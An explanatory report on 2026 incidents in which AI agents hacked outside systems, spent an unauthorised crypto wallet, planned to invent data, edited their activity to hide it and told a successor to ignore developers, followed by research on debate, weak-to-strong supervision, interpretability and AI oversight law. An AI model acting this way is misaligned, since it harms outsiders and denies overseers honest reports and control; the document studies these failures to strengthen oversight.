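Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October together with several similar cases. In one, Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 to stop before finally submitting a form, but the model expected another confirmation page and submitted the form several times. In another, an unreleased model sent a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In a more serious case, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the university's server to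 finish its calculations.

Anthropic attributed most of this to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) adds that the company was changing its training to make this less likely. The word fits the university case better than the murder tip, where no restriction blocked Claude.

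### Security tests that reached outsiders

The best-documented case occurred while AISI was testing how well seven models could hack. In 122 runs in late July 2026, agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

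Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, going beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. It also sent messages and files, some with harmful contents, directly to real people. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

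AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert. Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

AISI hadn't expected anything this severe. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear to the agent to have no permitted solution. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, since agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed.

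Anthropic's own cases, which later led the company to write about biased reasoning and recklessness, were more accidental. Nolan (2026) describes three of them in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*. Anthropic had asked Claude to retrieve hidden information from a simulated network and told it that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because an outside contractor had set up the test wrongly.

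Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Anthropic said the model continued even after it had apparent evidence that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so before it was taken down. The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company wasn't part of the exercise. None of the victims had noticed anything before Anthropic told them.

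Anthropic ran these tests without the filters and monitoring it uses for released models, but the models still had their usual safety training. The people who set up the tests expected Claude to attack computers, but not those of strangers. In a similar case at Meta, a testing error gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness at another company. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test, as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports.

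Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, was unimpressed by talk of AI going rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. That fairly describes much of what happened in Anthropic's tests. It fits AISI's worst run less well, since nobody had asked the agent to deceive a stranger, and it doesn't cover agents whose task had nothing to do with hacking.

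### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal had blocked the agent but that it "didn't accept no for an answer", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

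The damage was small. The portal held only totals and averages, with no patients' histories or bank details. The agent saw some unpublished statistics and the names of internal files, read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and saved a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen any patient records. The agent was for internal use and did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

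Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI had sent it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the gap between August and September by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

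This case is better evidence about independent decisions than the hacking tests, although it did less damage than some of them. The person who set the task had no reason to think about computer intrusion, because a human research assistant who couldn't find a figure on a public website would normally report that it wasn't available.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after the site had refused its request. In another case from June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to finish a task and used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. A third model was looking up public information when it got into an organisation's internal system and made changes there. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*,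 it kept its access even after someone had undone the changes, downloaded 147,451 rows from private tables and didn't mention any of this to the system that graded it.

### Months before anyone knew

AISI was the fastest of these organisations to discover what its agents were doing, and it took three days. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the Medicare break-in and more than two months to find the cryptocurrency payment. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the murder tip. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outsiders' systems in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

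The companies had records of what the agents did, but nobody had read them. Wiener described a similar situation in 1960, in which people can understand a machine's behaviour but do so too late. The delay mattered little for a tip in a spam folder, but it could have been serious if an agent had found patients' records or a way to stay on a hospital's network.

Sometimes outsiders made a case public before the company did. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had seen roughly 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It had known about the posts but hadn't regarded them as a security incident.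 It promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

Later that month OpenAI announced that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. The agents had the images because the company trains its models partly on users' data, after removing names and other identifying details. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the images showed real people, according to Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents.

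### Nineteen cases or tens of thousands

Published counts of incidents differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mainly because they count different things. OpenAI had described 19 cases on its disclosure page by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that when OpenAI published its first six reports in September, it warned that they were neither complete nor evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. One report can also cover many actions.

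*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the list more useful. But 18 of the cases come from METR's own tests, where it picked the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic may publish more than its rivals, so the list can't show whose agents behave worst. METR also notes that it would have missed anything the companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

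The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 reports between October 2025 and March 2026 by searching posts on X. This method can catch incidents that no company would announce, but it depends on who notices a problem and decides to post about it, and on whether their account is accurate. A rise in such posts could mean that agents are behaving worse or that more people are using them.

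In September the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. This is the largest figure but the least informative, because News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) explains that it included unsuccessful attempts and some cases in which testers had been trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

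None of these numbers is a rate, because none comes with a count of the times an agent behaved as it should. Even where that count exists, the rate depends greatly on what is included. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. The wider search found four among about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. AISI's figure was one run in 12, on a single difficult task with the filters off. Any of these would be a poor guide to an agent that answers a shop's email. The roughly 2 per cent from the coding sessions is a closer guide, though coding agents have more opportunities to do damage than most.

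### What the agents were after

In most of these cases, the agent was trying to finish its task. In one case it looked for figures on medical spending because someone had asked for them, and in another it spent someone else's cryptocurrency because the task required a payment. AISI concluded that the deception in its worst run was also a by-product of trying to solve the challenge. The agents' behavior can be explained without assuming that they hated people, feared being switched off or wanted power for its own sake.

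Some actions by AI agents that sound like conspiracies may have had mundane purposes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes two such cases involving OpenAI agents. In one, several agents working together on a spreadsheet couldn't open one another's files, so they uploaded it to a public website where the others could fetch it. OpenAI found that a faulty file system had contributed to the problem. In the other, an agent already had the data it needed but put the file online so that its browser would have a source to cite.

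Other agents seem to have tried to look successful. One that couldn't find some historical data proposed, in notes for its own later use, to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. OpenAI found similar notes in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The grading of tasks can encourage such behaviour, as it did when the tomato agent learned to wear its bucket. In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and didn't consistently flag how it had obtained them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, sees reason to believe that OpenAI's scoring programs had rewarded successful cheating.

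The agents' own explanations are as hard to trust here as in the controlled tests. The model that used the cryptocurrency wallet to make the payment wrote that it might not have permission, then that anyone could steal the money anyway, and later that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

The lack of any wish for power is less reassuring than it seems, because Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals doesn't require one. Some of these agents did take money or access on a small scale because it helped with their task. Thorstad's distinction is useful here, because an agent that takes one payment or one set of credentials is very different from one that takes whatever it can get. The incidents support the claim that agents sometimes take money or access to complete a task, but provide little evidence that they keep accumulating them. METR judged that an agent operation able to withstand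 a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond anything the agents in its catalogue had shown they could do.

A few cases don't fit this explanation. An unreleased OpenAI model inserted instructions unrelated to the task into 27 summaries of its own work, including one instruction that told its successor to ignore the developers' messages. In one summary, it wrote, "You do not answer to corporations or governments." OpenAI said this was extremely rare and found no obvious way it could have earned the model a higher score. The text resembles messages people write to talk chatbots out of their rules, so the model may have been repeating a familiar pattern, but that is a guess. Another agent knew it wasn't allowed to use the internet but kept developing a way to connect after it had found another route to the answer, and even after the task was over. An unreleased model also published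 its test results online after OpenAI had told it to keep them private, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

People had foreseen the general pattern. Researchers had written about reward hacking for years beforehand, and OpenAI had warned its users about lost data. But probably no one at Anthropic had foreseen a false witness statement in a Philadelphia murder case. Some precautions work without anticipating such specifics. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, and Anthropic has cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations. This would have prevented most of the cases that reached outsiders, but it can't help customers whose agents need the internet to do their jobs.

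## Can people check decisions they could not have made themselves?

Customers who can't cut their agents off from the internet have to check what the agents do there. They may be able to do this even if an agent is better at the job than they are, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If they try the prime numbers in order as divisors, they will succeed on the 23rd. If an agent tells them that the answer is 83 and 97, they need only one multiplication to check it. With numbers of 600 digits, a laptop can still do the multiplication in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the factors.

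People can check an AI agent's factorization of a number by multiplying the factors, even if the agent is dishonest and nobody knows how it found them. Similarly, a computer can check every line of a proof written in the language Lean, which let people trust some of the AI proofs of 2026 before they understood them. People still have to read the theorem itself carefully. If an engineer mistypes the conditions of a theorem about bridges so that no bridge could meet them, Lean will accept a proof that every bridge that meets them is safe.

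Some claims about a decision can also be easier to check than others. If an AI agent plans a delivery round, a dispatcher can confirm on a map that it visits all 40 addresses and is 210 kilometres long, but cannot as easily confirm that no shorter round exists. People can therefore often check that a decision is good enough even when they cannot check that it is the best.

### Decisions without a quick test

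For some decisions, the evidence comes much too late. Suppose an AI system manages a pension fund and beats the usual strategy in 55 per cent of years. Its clients would need nearly 400 years of results to rule out luck by the usual statistical standard. A dam that cracks after 30 years is an unmistakable failure, but engineers may have built many more dams to the same design by then.

Other decisions have no agreed test. Two economists can agree on exactly how a housing plan will affect rents and still disagree about whether the city should adopt it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that AI lags in fields such as creative writing and the design of experiments, where a program can't easily verify the result. In these fields, developers rely largely on experts' judgements or on scores from other models.

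Speed is a problem even when each check is easy. An agent that acts once a second takes 28,800 actions in an eight-hour day, and a person who needs 30 seconds to check each one gets through 960. They can review the rest later, but Wiener warned that criticism may be useless if it comes too late. For example, a late reviewer can still rename a badly named file but can't recall a payment that has already left the country.

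When people can't check each decision an AI system makes, they can test the system instead. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and that models may recognise a test. Contrary to OpenAI's expectations, one of its studies found that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

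### Debate between two models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that people supervise a stronger system by having two equally capable systems debate. Each defends a different answer, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The judge doesn't need to be able to find the answer. If one debater says that a 900-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices and the other replies that clause 212 forbids it, the judge can read clause 212. The proposal depends on a lie being harder to defend than the truth against an equally skilled opponent. It could fail if the true argument is long and technical while the false one is short and appealing, or if the debaters cooperate to mislead the judge.

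In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see, and much less when the judge had the same information. That is discouraging, because someone judging a superhuman plan might have all the evidence and still not be able to follow it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested several forms of debate on 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology, read a short debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. About half started with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily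 be due to chance.

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The debate group had also started lower than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. Accuracy was highest, at 65.3 per cent, when the researchers combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to confident judges. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

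Judges were also right more often when they were confident. In the pooled results, 61.3 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 75 per cent of those given with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of the answers met that standard, so a company that acted on these and looked harder at the rest would still have most of the answers to check.

The evidence is mixed on whether a weaker AI model can replace the human judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall may have been due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 per cent, to 70.1 per cent, and that AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs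 did better, at 78.5 per cent.

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such differences. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees. Neither has to defend a position it would not have chosen. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In one pair, the debater solved 62.5 per cent of the logic puzzles alone, and the judge solved 12.5 per cent. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

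A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This would mean the method takes little work, but the experiment covered only five pairs, and a program could verify every answer in it. The method hasn't passed the same test on questions without a right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports debates on subjective questions, where researchers couldn't calculate the judges' accuracy.

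### Training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements

Developers also need judgments of a model's output to train it, and when the model is better than its supervisors, those judgments will sometimes be wrong. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by using a small AI model in place of a human supervisor. The small model labelled examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model on its labels. The larger model did better than the small one, so it had done more than imitate it. On language tasks, training with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 could bring GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from text, so the labels mainly had to show it which task to do.

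The researchers measured success as the share of the gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 60 per cent. Nobody could calculate this percentage for decisions beyond human ability, because nobody would have the correct labels.

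The method also depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes, because a student can ignore scattered errors more easily than consistent ones. If the teacher always approves answers that sound confident, the student may learn to sound confident. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that faulty reasoning is acceptable. In the three pairs where debate helped, it reduced the rate of wrongly approved answers by 7 to 10 percentage points.

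Some researchers have combined the two proposals by using debates to produce the scores. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models with an AI judge that read a solution, a critique and a reply. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that such training reduces reward hacking, compared with ordinary scoring by an AI model. They also cite an experiment from the same year in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A judge that does well in a single test may therefore do worse after a model has trained against it for a long time.

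### As the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how supervision gets harder as the supervised system pulls ahead. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If a supervisor's rating in some contest is d points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

This gives 50 per cent for equal ratings, about 9 per cent for a 400-point gap and 1 per cent for an 800-point gap. But a model's skill as a supervisor may grow faster or slower than its general ability, so the researchers rated models separately in four games. These were debate, the party game Mafia, a search for faults hidden in a program, and a wargame in which one model monitors another at a fictional company.

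Another proposal is a chain of supervisors, in which people trust one model to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. Each check is easier when the gap between models is small, but every check has to succeed. If each of four checks has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all four succeed is only 41 per cent.

With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the search for faults and 9.4 per cent in the wargame. These chances generally fell further as the gap grew. The higher figure for debate is close to chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

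These figures don't show how well any company supervises its models, because the games are simple, the researchers told the models to play deceptive roles, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The differences between games may be more useful than the percentages. In debate, greater general ability made models better judges but didn't make them more successful debaters. In the search for faults, greater ability helped the model hiding the fault more than the model looking for it. People may therefore be able to choose forms of supervision in which greater ability helps the supervisor more than the model being supervised.

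Engels and colleagues also considered what happens if supervision has to succeed repeatedly. A method that usually works may not be good enough if a single failure is permanent. For example, if each new generation of AI had a 10 per cent chance of escaping supervision for good, the chance that none of seven generations escapes would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

### Reading a model's internal activity

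Supervisors could learn more if they saw how a model reached its decision. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, including what these numbers represent.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, into words. One copy of the model describes an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, which is hard to achieve if the description omits something important. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this doesn't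 directly reward the descriptions for being faithful. One description mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model had read. Researchers can catch a mistake like this by checking the text, but they can't easily catch an invented claim about the model's reasoning.

Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor that used the descriptions found the motive in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, but the rate with other tools was less than 3 per cent.

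The descriptions can also help researchers find out whether a model has recognised that it is being tested but hasn't said so. The descriptions showed signs of this recognition on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular programming test, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was concentrating on safety work that could help within about 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had previously tried to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks, which proved difficult. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier,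 according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Another reason for the change, according to Lindsey, is that the text a model writes while it works is becoming a poorer guide to what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People therefore have a greater need for tools that read activations, but those tools still make mistakes.

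Some researchers are more hopeful about fully understanding AI models. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that the individual units of large language models, called neurons, are much easier to interpret than most people had thought. In a preliminary study of one model, he estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons' signals had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but rejects the idea that it nearly solves interpretability. Even if people know what each neuron does, they still have to work out how a great many of them combine in a single decision.

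In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using single neurons for safety work. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than programs trained on labelled examples.

Even if people could read a model perfectly, that would not show them that its decision was right. A patient who could read her surgeon's mind might see that he meant well and still not know whether she needed the operation. Knowing the system's goal would still help a great deal because, as Bostrom argued against Vinge, people could then predict much of the result without following the plan.

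### Can every decision be explained?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for some decisions of a superintelligence, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using 100 facts about the applicant. A complete explanation would list all the facts and all the network's weights, and nobody would learn much from it. A short one might name the two most important facts, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

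The short explanation is more misleading in some cases than in others. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system adds up points and refuses anyone with a total below zero. If an applicant's debts and missed payments subtract 50 points and the other 98 facts can add at most 30, those two facts fully justify the refusal. If each of the 100 facts adds or subtracts about one point, no two of them are enough to justify it. Even then, the bank can run the system again with one fact changed and tell the applicant accurately that she would have got the loan if she had owed 3,000 euros less.

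Yampolskiy also makes a general argument from data compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He infers that some decisions have no accurate explanation simpler than the whole model and its data. This follows if an explanation has to preserve everything that went into the decision. But people usually want an explanation to answer a particular question, such as whether an applicant's religion affected the decision, and that answer can be short and completely accurate.

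His own account of an ideal explanation makes the problem look smaller, because the reason a decision is right can be much simpler than the process that led to it. He describes an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision is correct, as when a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A person may be able to follow that proof even if the program examined millions of positions to find it. Similarly, the factors 83 and 97 fully explain why 8,051 is not prime, regardless of how someone found them.

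Yampolskiy replies that some proofs are too long or too difficult for any person. The AI proofs of 2026 support him, since mathematicians have struggled to learn anything from some of them. He adds an argument from Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof in a given formal system. This argument is weaker because it treats decisions as mathematical statements, and Yampolskiy admits that translating them this way may not preserve their meaning.

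A developer could allow a system to make only decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy advises against this because the system would then sometimes pass over the best decision, which could be dangerous. That is a real drawback, but people may choose to accept it. A hospital might reasonably prefer a treatment plan that its doctors can check to one that does slightly better on average but that nobody can understand. His claim is probably true of some decisions, but it leaves open how many important ones it applies to.

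### People who approve without checking

People also fail to check decisions that they could understand. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts relied on faulty data from an ordinary accounting program called Horizon to convict more than 900 local post office operators of theft, fraud or false accounting. Many of the accused insisted that the program's figures were wrong, but the courts generally presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

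Sending more decisions to a person can make their checking worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired as requests pile up. If an automatic filter passes on too few of an agent's actions, harmful ones get through, but if it passes on too many, the reviewer starts approving them without looking properly. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are harmful. If a filter picks out 100 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, the reviewer might stay fresh enough to stop 7. If all 1,000 go to the reviewer, they might stop only 3. The paper's result follows from its assumption that reviewers tire, without data from real people, but it still gives a reason not to assume that more requests for approval mean more safety.

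People often give an agent a standing permission so that it doesn't have to keep asking. The owner of a small firm might let her agent pay any invoice under 200 euros. A year later the firm receives ten times as many invoices, the agent has access to a second bank account, and she has forgotten the rule. Every payment is still within her permission, but she never considered these conditions when she gave it. Experts can make the same mistake, as AISI did with open internet access in its hacking tests. If a permission expired after a few months, someone would at least have to think about it again.

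### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Companies that develop such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

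- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

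These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision, or to be capable of making it. A bank could comply even if nobody could explain its mortgage system's weights, as long as the staff could interpret the results and overrule them. Whether they would do so depends on how much time the bank gives them. A clerk with 500 applications to process by evening may know about automation bias and still accept whatever the system recommends. The Act classifies systems largely by what people use them for, so an agent that manages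 someone's email and pays their bills will generally fall outside Article 14.

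## Is this a realistic worry for the next few years?

AI agents could go wrong before 2030 in two very different ways. An agent that manages someone's email and pays their bills might cancel a stranger's booking or delete the wrong folder, and its owner would find out, apologise and take away its access. Or agents might become so capable and so well hidden that people could no longer stop them or undo what they had done. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI loss of control* that academics, AI companies and governments now all discuss "loss of control". The term can mean either kind of failure, and part of the argument about the incidents of 2026 comes from this ambiguity.

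Smaller harms of this kind already happen. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, describes an Australian man who reportedly used an AI agent to get into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April and deleted the company's database and all its backups.

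Such accidents could become more common even if agents become safer. If a million people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 harmed somebody, there would be 100 cases a day. If agents then became ten times as safe and people used them twenty times as much, there would be 200 a day. The severity of each case depends mostly on what people connect the agents to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in November that events that had so far happened in cyberspace could easily happen in financial markets.

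It is much harder to say whether people could permanently lose the ability to correct AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February, defined "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts judged that the systems of the time weren't capable enough to cause this but were improving in relevant ways. They also said that specialists disagreed widely about how likely it was. The report came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

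In September, a United Nations scientific panel set a lower threshold. It defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. By that standard, OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents in July, because they were inside Hugging Face's systems from the 11th to the 13th and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until the 19th. By the stricter standard it didn't, since people could still intervene once they knew. Someone could therefore agree with Russell on all the facts behind his claim that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, and still deny that people have lost control of AI.

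### Rogue agents, genies or poor security

John Thickstun, a machine learning researcher at Cornell University, accepts that the incidents show an alignment problem, in which the AI pursues its objective in a way its operator didn't intend. But he told Anadolu that this is far from the science-fiction scenario of a system that quickly becomes too intelligent for people to control. He also distrusts the companies' accounts of their own incidents, because talk of powerful systems attracts investment. That talk may also help a company like OpenAI get regulations that put the largest developers at the centre of oversight. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport is also suspicious, and suggests in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the real AI story of the summer was the uncertain finances of companies about to sell shares to the public.

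The companies do have these incentives, but hype can't explain much of the evidence. AISI, a government body with no shares to sell, found similar behaviour in its own tests. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki until outsiders reported it, which a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to do. Schneier told Anadolu that people first suggested the Hugging Face attack was a marketing gimmick, but that this became harder to believe as more cases emerged.

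Schneier compares the agents to the genie of folklore, who grants exactly what someone asked for in a way they didn't want. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, he notes that AISI, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, published the exact prompt it gave its agents. After reading it, he concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. One of his readers pointed out that AISI had told the agents in the prompt to keep trying different methods and tools if the first approach failed.

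The genie comparison fits the gym booking very well. It also makes the danger easier to understand, because a genie can cause harm without malice or plans of its own. But a loophole explains only why the agent did something its instructions hadn't ruled out. In AISI's worst run, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when a stranger challenged it. An agent that hides what it did is harder to correct, whether or not anyone had told it not to hide it.

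The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the best-developed sceptical position. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argued that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. They regarded AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and thought that doing so would not require drastic new policies. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that their essay has remained popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

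The events of the summer changed some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, before a model reaches customers. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as hacking.

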